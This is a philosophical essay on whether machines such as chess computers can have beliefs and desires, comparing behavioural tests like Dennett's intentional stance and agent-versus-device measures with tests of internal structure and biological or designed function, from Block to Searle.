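Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing intentional descriptions with a definite set of rivals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider two ways of explaining how a system responds to its inputs. A device follows a rule that fixes its response to each situation. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

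P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible device rules. In the most general version, a rule that takes *n* bits to write down has weight 2⁻ⁿ in the average, so each extra bit halves the weight.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The paper also considers the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as wanting to win at Go is easy.

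Orseau and colleagues tried out a small version of the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the balloons, and a device's response could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it. Converted into bits, the costs of explaining some of the paths were as follows:

| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
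|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device |

A short rule explains the triangle's path in the second row better than the desire to avoid walls that an onlooker might attribute to it. The last row is less informative because both explanations are slightly worse than blind guessing, which takes two bits a step with four possible directions, or 200 bits for the whole path. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device because it assumes that one of the two explanations must be right.

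The result also depends on which kinds of agent the researchers consider. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but switched to another before reaching it. Explaining this path took 93 bits if the triangle was treated as a device, 133 if it was treated as an agent with a fixed goal, and only 44 if it was treated as an agent that could change its goal. The triangle therefore counted as an agent only if the researchers had included agents with changeable goals.

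In the general version, one possible device rule is a program that works out the best way to reach any goal we supply. Adding a goal to this program produces a device that behaves exactly like an agent. As Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description, however long we watch it. They suggest counting computing time as well as length. But the time agents spend planning isn't counted in the agent explanations, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on agents to compensate. We can't determine how large this penalty should be from the system's behaviour.

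*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related score that measures how accurately we can predict a system's choices by assuming they serve a given goal. A system that always did as badly as possible could also score well, because its choices would be just as predictable. The paper notes that some people would prefer to give such a system a negative score. The psychiatric patient who does the opposite of whatever people suggest raises a similar question.

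### A goal for every machine

These tests consider only some goals, or give more weight to simple ones. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, examine what happens if we may ascribe any beliefs and goals to a system. They imagine an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns what the system senses, together with a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. This environment represents the beliefs and goals we ascribe to the system, and need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

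We may ascribe the environment *E* to a system that behaves in way *B* if, for every other possible way of behaving *B*′:

P(success at least once | *B*, *E*) ≥ P(success at least once | *B*′, *E*)

A system passes the test if it acts as well as anything could if the world were as *E* describes and success were its goal. Every system passes for some *E*. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, no action is worse than any other.

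That is a trivial case, but McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, there is an environment in which its actual behaviour is the *only* best one. We suppose that any departure from that behaviour would permanently ruin the system's prospects. A frozen chess computer then counts as perfectly rational, because we can attribute to it the belief that making a move would be fatal. Random behaviour can never be the only best option, because whenever it is best, each of the fixed behaviours it mixes would do equally well.

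McGregor and colleagues describe this as a sort of "no-go theorem" and a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every predictable system is ideal for some goal, being ideal for a goal cannot set agents apart. The challenge is serious but not fatal, because Orseau and colleagues can give little weight to a goal that just lists everything the system does. But then the preference for short descriptions, rather than the idea of rational action, separates agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to determine which ascriptions are better or more natural.

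*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal states. This is too pessimistic in one respect. Once people agree on the possible goals, the rival rules and the weight of each, the triangle's path determines which description is better. But people who disagree about whether a machine has beliefs may also disagree about which rival rules are fair.

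### Nickel spheres that seem to hunt

The physicists Snezhko and Aranson, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built a physical system that tests these ideas outside a computer. They floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. According to beim Graben (2014), in *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, the spheres began to rotate and stir the water, then lined up in chains, which formed a snake that pumped water out at both ends. When one end pumped harder than the other, or a plastic bead blocked one end, the snake swam off. The snake, which Aranson joked had a very bad temper, wandered about and picked up loose spheres, growing and speeding up.

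Physicists explain these magnetic surface swimmers with Newton's laws and the equations for magnetism and fluid flow. That alone doesn't show that the swimmers fail the strict test, since the Martians could explain a stockbroker in the same way. The swimmers fail if a simple description without beliefs covers the same behaviour, and one apparently does: the snake drifts around, loose spheres attach to it when it meets them, and it speeds up as it grows. Calling this hunting would make more sense if the snake took a detour around an obstacle to reach a distant sphere, or varied its approach when one method failed. Nothing in beim Graben's description suggests that it does either, so it seems to belong with the triangle that turns at walls.

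Beim Graben nevertheless counts the swimmers as intentional systems. He excludes the lectern and a frictionless pendulum because they are in equilibrium, and the only desire we could ascribe to them is to carry on as they are. The magnetic field keeps supplying the swimmers with energy, and he argues that they get rid of it as effectively as they can. He takes this to satisfy Dennett's assumption of rationality. But he says the same of a layer of fluid that starts to circulate when heated from below, so his standard of rationality is very low.

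He therefore distinguishes intentional systems, which are things predictable from the intentional stance, from "true believers", Dennett's term for things that really have beliefs. He argues that being an intentional system is necessary for having beliefs but not sufficient, because the stance sometimes works for the wrong reasons. He presents this as a reading of Dennett, but Dennett wrote that being reliably predictable from the stance is all there is to being a true believer, so it is better to treat this as a rival view.

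To find a sufficient condition, beim Graben looks for something that stays the same when observers change places. He models it on thermal equilibrium. Every body is in equilibrium with itself, and if one body is in equilibrium with a second, the second is in equilibrium with the first. If the second is also in equilibrium with a third, so is the first. Similarly, he requires a true believer to be able to ascribe beliefs and desires to itself. If Anna takes the intentional stance towards Ben, Ben must be able to take it towards Anna, and if Ben also takes it towards Carla, Anna must be able to take it towards Carla.

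This condition excludes the swimmers, but it probably also excludes mice and newborn children, who may have beliefs without being able to ascribe any. It is also hard to apply to the chess computer. Many chess programs choose a move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply, which looks a lot like taking the intentional stance. Whether the program ascribes a desire to its opponent depends on whether it has states about the opponent's desires, so we would need to know whether the program has intentionality before we could apply the condition.

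### The computer that passes

The strict test without this addition does better than a test that accepts every useful description. It excludes lightning and the lectern, probably excludes the swimmers, and distinguishes a computer that is playing from one that has crashed.

However, the test can produce false negatives. A woman who is awake but completely paralysed may be thinking about many things, yet "nothing will happen" predicts her movements as easily as it predicts the frozen computer's. A defender could reply that she would act on her beliefs if the paralysis wore off. But the frozen computer would also make good moves if someone repaired it, so a test that counts what a system *would* do can no longer distinguish it from a computer that is playing.

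The more serious difficulty is that the game-playing computer passes these tests. Its opponent saves many bits by using belief-and-desire language, its replies to threats meet Bennett's condition, and the statement that it wants to win is far shorter than its program. Dennett would accept this result, but many of his critics think that such a computer has no beliefs. For them it is a false positive, like lightning, but much harder to exclude.

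*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that the algorithms of AI systems rule out real agency. It replies that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating these systems as agents should be at least good evidence that they are agents, especially if we can't explain them in any other way. But the critics reject the criterion. A follower of Searle can agree that the intentional stance saves 78 bits a game and that nothing simpler would save as many. The saving shows that the computer's moves follow a pattern we can describe as trying to win, but not whether following such a pattern is enough for having beliefs.

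Raising the threshold until the chess computer failed would not help either, because a mouse would probably fail first. A good player can often narrow the computer's next move down to three out of 30, and few people could predict a mouse's next movement that well.

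## Internal structure and function as independent tests

A chess computer passes even strict tests of how well belief-and-desire language predicts its moves, but many critics still think it has no beliefs. To support this, they need some other fact about the machine. They could look at the internal process that produces its moves, or at its history, which may determine what the machine and its parts are for. They can study both without first deciding whether the machine believes anything, so either might provide an independent test.

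### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block gave the best-known argument for examining a system's internal structure in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It concerns the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

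The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

The intentional stance works very well on this machine. If the judge mentions that it is raining and later asks whether to take an umbrella, she can expect the machine to say yes, because someone who believed it was raining and wanted to help would say yes. Yet Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". By "intelligence" he meant having any thought or reason at all, not cleverness. The machine only matches strings of letters, and if it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of it.

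Block gave a similar example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. Both opponents can predict his moves by asking what a strong player would want to do. But their success is evidence about the grandmaster at the other board, not about Jones.

Block claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking it up, is not thinking. He accepted that a programmed machine can have intelligence of its own if its programmers give it general methods for learning and solving problems, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. He also accepted that a mind need not work like a human one. If we traded films and scientific papers with Martians and then discovered that their psychology was very different from ours, we would not conclude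 that they can't think.

An ordinary chess program compares possible continuations, often in positions that nobody has seen before, instead of copying its moves from anyone. Block's argument therefore doesn't rule out that the program thinks, but it doesn't show that it does, either. Block said that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say what this richness is. He compared himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, without having a better definition. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but classifying a chess computer requires knowing how much richness is enough.

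### Whether such a table could exist

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He cited an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences in English. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what something is.

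The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and transmitting information (*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, 2014). He later summarized the result as no more than a few seconds (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015).

Block and Shieber can both be right, because a criterion, unlike a definition, does not have to specify what intelligence is. If no table could be big enough, an hour of sensible conversation may be a reliable sign that a machine is doing more than looking up answers, but it does not show what else the machine is doing. Block also imagined a computer that would not need a table, because it works out what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. He thought that this computer would not be thinking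 either.

In chess, smaller tables of this kind already exist. Programmers have stored the result of best play for positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. A computer can look up the result of each legal move and choose the best, without searching ahead. So one machine may calculate its moves in the middle of a game and look them up at the end, while an opponent who expects good moves is right throughout. Looking up a move doesn't seem to rule out having beliefs about the position. If it did, the machine might have such beliefs at move 30 and none at move 60. Grandmasters also play many opening moves from memory, and nobody thinks they have no beliefs about the board until they start to calculate. Whether a player has such beliefs probably depends on what else it can do.

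These tables also show that stored answers need not come from a person, since a program found the moves by working backwards from checkmate. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a similar argument about conversation. If scientists had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table, and no person would have to invent the replies. The table would have to include pauses, since a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. He thinks people dismiss the table too easily because they think about the simple program that searches it and not about the table as a whole.

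McDermott is right that Block can't always credit the programmers with the intelligence, but it doesn't follow that converting the program into a table preserves mental states. A shopkeeper may work out the price of every quantity of apples up to a hundred and write the prices on a card. An assistant who reads a price from the card gives the same answer as the shopkeeper without multiplying. If believing and reasoning depend on a process like multiplication, they may have taken place while the program was filling in the table, not during the conversation.

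*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine in Block's example is shown to lack intelligence by its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, and so questions whether the example gives us any reason to look inside the machine. The dispute is still relevant because similar questions arise about language models. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) asks whether they also work by memorisation and table look-up, and argues that they partly use representations.

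### Stich on mistakes and puppets

The American philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that Dennett's account fits badly even with the way we ascribe beliefs to people. Dennett's ideal intentional system believes what it ought to believe, given its senses, needs and history, so it believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. People do not, and we can easily describe them when they fall short of this ideal.

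Stich disputes Dennett's view that when a prediction fails, we first revise what we took the person to know or want. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Similarly, an astronaut may send a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These are ordinary explanations in terms of belief, but they make no sense for an ideally rational system, which would not miscalculate or forget.

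Stich also describes an engineer called Oscar, who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning. But nobody could have known at the time that the data implied it, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Oscar's defence depends on the fact that he did not believe the equation, although an ideal reasoner would have.

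Dennett could allow for imperfect intentional systems by starting with the ideal and specifying how a particular person's memory or reasoning falls short of it. Stich prefers this to insisting on perfect rationality, but he thinks the ideal is unnecessary because we measure other people against ourselves. We add badly ourselves, so we can easily describe a boy who adds badly. We have much more trouble making sense of a safety officer who sees the red light, remembers that it means he must evacuate the building, and says that it never occurred to him to do so.

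If Stich is right, how easily we can describe a machine in terms of beliefs depends partly on how much its mistakes resemble ours. When a chess computer on its weakest setting allows mate, we naturally say that it overlooked the threat, because human beginners often do the same. A program with equally serious but stranger weaknesses would be harder to describe this way, though that alone would not show that it had fewer beliefs.

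Stich thinks beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, so he regards facts about internal structure as relevant. He supports this with Dennett's concession that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered they were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich points out that we could still use the intentional stance to predict the puppets' behaviour as well as before. If the puppets have no beliefs, being predictable in this way is not enough for having beliefs.

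An interpretivist could answer that the predictions succeed because of the Martians' beliefs rather than the puppets'. This seems reasonable, and it fits Jones and the grandmasters too. But the interpretivist can only say it after finding out who controls the puppets, and the puppets' behaviour alone does not reveal that.

Stich holds that beliefs are internal states with a certain organisation. Neuroscientists might discover that human brains contain nothing organised in that way, and Stich accepts that there would then be no beliefs. Dennett wanted to avoid this consequence. Most people would rather reject Stich's theory than conclude that nobody has ever believed anything.

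### States that combine in many ways

Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients* (2021), propose a more definite condition than Block's "richness". They argue that true intentional systems are systematically flexible, meaning that their representations and goals can combine with a wide variety of others to produce many kinds of behaviour. A woman who wants to capture a bishop has ideas of moving, taking and winning that she also uses when she rearranges furniture or follows an election, whereas a chess program's states affect only its chess. Nye and Yoldas conclude that nothing about the program itself makes these states definitely about chess. We describe them that way because of what we built the program to do.

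They spell out the condition with success semantics, a theory developed by the philosopher J. T. Whyte. According to this theory, a state represents that P if it tends to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if P were true. For example, a state of Mary's brain represents that there is a desk in her room. If she wants exactly one desk, this state leads her to refuse a friend's offer of another. If she wants to write a letter, it may lead her to go to her room. Both actions would achieve her goal if there were a desk there.

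Similarly, a state is a goal that O if it tends to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those representations were accurate. Because the definitions of goals and representations rely on each other, Whyte starts from basic goals, which we can identify without mentioning representations. A state is a basic goal for something if getting that thing ends the state and makes the system more likely, when the state returns, to repeat what it did to get it. The taste of cherries does both for someone who craves it. A hard blow to the stomach may also end the craving, but it doesn't make the person more likely to seek another blow when the craving returns.

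This condition gives a reason to exclude Block's machine without appealing to its programmers. The machine has a separate entry for each conversation, so it apparently has no single state that occurs whenever someone mentions a desk and can combine with different goals. The condition also excludes the thermostat, whose one state only switches the heating on and off.

The chess program is a less clear case. Its record that White has a bishop on c4 can affect whether it defends a pawn, offers an exchange or moves its king, so its states combine in various ways, but only within chess. Nye and Yoldas think this range is too narrow, but they accept all vertebrates, octopuses, crustaceans, bees and spiders. A bee feeds, navigates and communicates, which is more than the program does. But they don't say how many kinds of activity are enough, and any exact number would be arbitrary.

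Nye and Yoldas want a condition for intentionality so that they can decide what can be a moral patient, meaning something to which we can owe duties not to harm it and to benefit it. Some philosophers think that only experiences are good or bad for someone. Others think that what matters is whether people get what they want, and still others add things such as friendship and knowledge. On all of these views, only a being with mental states can be harmed. Nye and Yoldas argue that mental states require intentionality and that intentionality requires systematic flexibility. If they are right, switching off a chess computer in the middle of a game does not wrong it, because it lacks this flexibility.

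Their argument is weakest on experience. They suggest that pains and itches represent disturbances in the body or involve urges to do something, but acknowledge that these experiences are less obviously about something than beliefs are. If a creature could suffer without its suffering being about anything, it could be harmed without being systematically flexible. In 2021 they also thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that any existing AI system was a moral patient, because those systems could perform only a narrow range of tasks. That reason no longer applies to all AI systems.

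### What a state is supposed to track

Even someone who looks inside a system may have trouble working out what its states are about. The number of rings in a tree matches its age, so we might say the rings represent how old it is. But as Nye and Yoldas report, the American philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that the rings are not mistaken when they fail to match the tree's age. Beliefs can be mistaken, so a theory of intentionality has to explain what makes a state wrong.

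A state isn't about something just because the two usually occur together. Suppose flies and small pellets both produce a state that makes a frog snap. The state occurs with flies or pellets more reliably than with flies alone, so if reliability settled what the state is about, it would be about flies or pellets, and the frog would make no mistake when it snapped at a pellet. To say that the frog is wrong about the pellets, we would have to say that the state is about flies alone.

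Dretske and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan both answered by appealing to function. Dretske held, roughly, that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. On Millikan's account, as Allen describes it, a honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because dances that matched the nectar's location helped earlier bees survive. If a bee's dance now sends the others to an empty field, it is still supposed to match the nectar's location, so it misrepresents where the nectar is rather than accurately representing the field.

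Theories of this kind, known as teleosemantics, explain functions by selection. The function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, because natural selection favoured ancestral glands for doing so. But having a function is not enough to represent something. De Souza Filho's *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* gives two conditions that, according to teleosemantics, a sensory state must meet to represent something. The behaviour it triggers must have a biological function, and the system must use the state as a stand-in for some condition outside itself. An eagle's wing has the function of soaring, but the eagle does not use the wing's state as a stand-in for anything else, so the wing represents nothing.

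### Why a broken heart still has a function

On this account, a thing keeps its function when it breaks down. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump blood, which is why it counts as broken. A stone does not pump blood either, but there is nothing wrong with it. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, distinguishes what a thing does within a larger system from what it is supposed to do. The two are the same in a healthy heart and different in a damaged one. Only something with a function can malfunction, so anyone who says the chess computer has broken down already accepts that it is supposed to do something.

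Tucker also distinguishes computing wrongly from not computing. He imagines three devices that should all respond to a certain input with no more than five volts. One does so. Another is damaged and gives nine volts, so it miscomputes, performing a computation other than the one it should. The last is so badly damaged that it gives no output. Tucker argues that this device isn't computing and therefore can't be miscomputing, just as a diagram can't misrepresent something unless it represents something. The same is true of a computer with a dead battery. In an earlier version of the paper, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker criticises the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini for counting every malfunction of a computing mechanism as a miscomputation.

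A chess computer that allows checkmate on its weakest setting is therefore computing as its makers intended. It miscomputes if a programming mistake makes it play an illegal move, and it computes nothing if it has no power. A program stuck in a loop is a mixed case, because the processor keeps executing instructions while the machine as a whole produces no move. Tucker allows for this, since he thinks a part can perform a different computation from the whole.

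Damage can change what a machine computes, or stop it computing, without changing what it is for. So a machine may even represent something wrongly while it is off. Suppose a chess computer saves the position and loses power, and someone then moves White's bishop on the board. If the saved record is supposed to match the board, it is now wrong. Likewise, if someone moves the bishop while a player is asleep, her belief about where it stands becomes false before she wakes up.

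But something can have a function without having beliefs. A toaster is supposed to brown bread and can malfunction, although none of its parts is about anything. The machine's function helps to show that it has intentionality only if the saved record is also the kind of state that can represent something.

### Four cases

In the table, the test of structure is Nye and Yoldas's condition, and the test of function is Millikan's and Dretske's idea of function, extended to artefacts.

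| Case | Do its states combine flexibly with many others? | Are its states supposed to match something? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer during play | Only within chess | Yes, if its makers' purposes count |
| Crashed computer with its program and memory intact | Only within chess | Yes, if its makers' purposes count |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, if its makers' purposes count |
| Sleeping person | Yes | Yes |

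Both tests give the right answer for the sleeper, whose behavior the intentional stance would not help anyone predict. The structure test does so only if we count what her states would do if she woke up. Block similarly described capacities as what a system would do if certain internal conditions held, and noted that a machine's ability to exercise a capacity might depend only on whether its fuses are intact.

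The crash makes no difference to the computer's results. If someone erased its memory, it would still be a machine for playing chess, but it would no longer have a record that was supposed to match the board. The thermostat fails only the test of structure, so the two tests can give different results for the same thing.

### Borrowed purposes and missing histories

Whether the chess computer passes the function test depends on whether its makers' purposes count. Natural selection gave hearts their function without anyone intending it, but people gave the computer its function. Like a map of a city, the computer's record of the board may be about the board only because of how people use it.

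Tucker mentions that people might have conflicting intentions for one device, so that it miscomputes by one standard but not by another. Suppose one owner uses the chess computer to play properly, while another has altered it to make illegal moves as a joke. An illegal move is then a fault by the first owner's standard and a success by the second's. Whether a person's belief about a chess position is false does not seem to depend on other people's plans in this way.

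A defender might point to programs that learn chess by playing against themselves. Training keeps changes that help a program win, which resembles natural selection, and the programmers may not know what a particular internal state does. People chose winning as the goal, but they also chose which sheepdogs to breed, and a sheepdog's beliefs about sheep are still its own. So human involvement in selection does not by itself show that the resulting functions are borrowed. Critics can reply that dogs already had states about the world before people began breeding them.

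Relying on history also has a strange consequence for people. Suppose an extremely unlikely accident produced an exact duplicate of a living woman. According to Allen, Millikan accepts that the duplicate might be conscious but would have no beliefs or desires, at least at first, because nothing that similar states did in the past would explain why its own states exist. Yet if the duplicate played Black, it would defend against mate as well as she would and say that it had seen the threat. No examination of its brain could distinguish it from her, and it would pass Nye and Yoldas's test immediately.

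Millikan's defenders can say that people's reactions to such an improbable case should not decide between theories, and that physically identical things can differ because of their history, as a banknote differs from a perfect forgery. But a banknote's value depends on who issued it, and it is much less obvious that believing something depends on one's ancestors. Allen suggests that history may matter for some scientific purposes and not for others. He says, for example, that it would make no difference to a prediction that he will end his sentence with a full stop.

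### Where to draw the lower limit

Critics of teleosemantics also object that it finds representation in too many places. It implies that a single-celled paramecium represents light, because it uses an internal state to move away from light and selection favoured this movement. Allen points out that Millikan's account would also count the ethylene released by acacia trees as intentional, although trees presumably have no minds. When kudu antelope browse on African acacias, the trees release ethylene, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind respond by producing more tannin, which can kill the antelope. De Souza Filho describes a similar case in the human body, where a hormone rises when the blood becomes too concentrated and the kidneys use it as a sign to correct this.

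De Souza Filho tries to exclude such cases with a structural condition. A system must have a constancy mechanism, which keeps a sensory state the same when the signals reaching the senses change but the thing it represents does not. For example, a grey cup looks evenly grey to us even when half of it is in shadow. The paramecium has no such mechanism, since its state depends directly on one kind of stimulus.

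Allen considers a different criterion, that a system can tell when its own representations are misleading. A thermostat can't do this, because it responds to someone bending its coil by hand as if the temperature had changed. Vervet monkeys may be able to, judging by an experiment that Allen reports as an anecdote. Low-ranking males treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching, but after a few experiences with a one-way mirror, they spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims discusses the philosopher Fred Adams's much stricter view, which requires states with conceptual content and so excludes plants and bacteria. Sims rejects a single threshold and argues for a scale from weak intentionality in simple organisms to strong intentionality in beings with concepts.

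These conditions would classify many of the same things differently, so anyone who uses one has to explain why it is the right one. De Souza Filho's reason is that we should say a state represents something only if this explains what we could not explain otherwise. For example, an animal may flee from predators that it sees from different angles and in different light. A separate causal explanation of each escape leaves out what the escapes have in common, which is that the animal represented a predator.

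This is a good reason, but it is close to Bennett's reason for saying that an animal wants food, which is that nothing simpler covers the same range of behaviour. De Souza Filho even describes the patterns he has in mind as real patterns in Dennett's sense. So although a constancy mechanism is part of a system's internal workings, the argument for choosing it as the test depends on which descriptions explain the most. Someone who denies that explanatory success is enough for intentionality will not accept the test on this basis.

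The condition is also awkward to apply to chess computers. A computer that recognises the pieces with a camera in changing light has a constancy mechanism, while one that receives typed moves may not, even if both run the same chess program. This is not quite a counterexample, because de Souza Filho proposed the condition for simple sensory states and assumed that beliefs represent things. But we can't apply that assumption to a chess computer without first establishing that it has beliefs.

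Allen thinks nobody needs to choose a condition in advance. People once identified gold by its colour, density, hardness and reactivity, and learned about its atomic structure only by comparing many samples. He suggests that scientists should similarly use the rival accounts of intentionality as starting points for comparing people, animals and machines. They might find that some shared structure explains most of what the accounts were trying to capture. But it is difficult to know which shared features matter. People and mice both have neurons, need food, have evolved and can use what they learn in many different ways. A chess computer has none of these features, and comparing people with mice will not show which of them, if any, it would need to have beliefs.

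## Whether having beliefs is more than being describable as having them

The impasse arises only if we assume that some of the things that belief-and-desire language fits really have beliefs and desires, while others do not. Anyone who looks inside a chess computer for what it lacks is already assuming this. Searle accepts the assumption, Dennett rejects it, and Quine thought that strict science has no use for it.

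### The thirsty lawn and the locked room

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three sentences about thirst. In the first, someone who has drunk nothing all day says "I am thirsty". In the second, someone says that a lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. In the third, someone says that the French "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

According to Searle, the person's thirst has intrinsic intentionality, which other philosophers call original. It is a desire to drink, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. The French words have derived intentionality, because they mean something only through the way French speakers use them. The lawn has as-if intentionality, which Searle does not count as a kind of intentionality. Calling a lawn thirsty is just a figurative way of describing how it absorbs water.

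Lightning is like the lawn, but a chess computer is more complicated. Its record of the position is about the board in the way a written record is, so the record has derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland, who describe this view in order to reject it, treat the computer's goal of winning as derived too, since people gave it that goal. But nobody gave the computer any anxiety about its king, so an opponent who calls it anxious is describing it as we describe the lawn. If the computer crashes but its memory survives, the record is still about the board, just as a closed book about Paris is still about Paris. But there is no longer any point in calling the computer anxious once it stops responding to threats.

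Searle's best-known argument that computers have no intentionality of their own concerns programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include that detail. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room, and people outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He follows English rules for matching the shapes he receives with shapes to hand back. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what the stories are about. Since he is doing everything the computer does, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

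Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His critics could say that he would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the only reason to believe in the second was the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough was the question in dispute. That is a fair reply to anyone who offers the answers as proof of understanding. But Searle's own failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing else in him understands it, unless he would have to know about any understanding in his head.

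Another suggestion was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle replied that he could do this computer's work too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know it. He accepted that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to ascribe intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, if we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would change our minds if we learned that a program explained its behaviour. We ascribe intentionality to dogs, he thought, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. So even Searle treated the usefulness of belief-and-desire language as evidence of intentionality, though he thought other facts could outweigh it.

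### If thermostats have beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle objected that if McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere." Telephones, adding machines and light switches would also have beliefs, and so might Searle's stomach, since we can describe digestion as information processing. Searle thought a theory of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which McCarthy's view could not do. He added that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise, anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

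The claim that thermostats have no beliefs is a premise of the argument from false positives. Searle openly asserted it without argument, as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins. He regarded any theory that contradicts it as false for that reason alone.

His objection is effective against the view that a thing has beliefs whenever it is useful to describe it as having them. It is weaker against Dennett's later standard of reliable and extensive prediction, because choosing to describe a hurricane as having beliefs doesn't make it meet that standard. Granting a thermostat a few beliefs also wouldn't end the study of minds, just as counting bacteria as living things doesn't stop biologists from investigating how they differ from whales.

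Searle can accept every premise of the argument from false positives and still deny that the search for intentionality stalls, because he never relied on belief-and-desire language to identify which systems have it. He thinks that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical properties, and that anything with equivalent causal powers would have it too. Martians might have it even if their brains were made of something else. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

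But Searle gives researchers no way to test an unfamiliar machine, though he is sure that a thermostat has no beliefs. Allen complains that Searle never says which properties of the brain are necessary for intentionality, or why biochemistry should matter to it as it obviously does to digestion. Searle also denies that passing a behavioural test could establish intentionality, so nothing an AI system did would convince him.

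### Consciousness and the sleeping player

In his later work, Searle made consciousness the source of all genuine intentionality. Other philosophers have connected the two in similar ways. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued against "separatism", their name for the view that consciousness and intentionality are independent. They held that what a thought is about can be part of what it is like to have the thought. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" gives some idea of this. We can take it to be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and the experience of understanding the same sounds changes with the reading.

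Fasching (2012) takes this idea further in *Intentionality and Presence*. He argues that when someone sees a glass, their experience just *is* the glass appearing to them, not an inner experience with a separate connection to the glass. Nothing appears to a machine without consciousness, so he thinks it is nonsense to suppose that the machine could be in the same intentional state as a person. He also holds that we cannot explain how consciousness is about things in terms of anything more basic.

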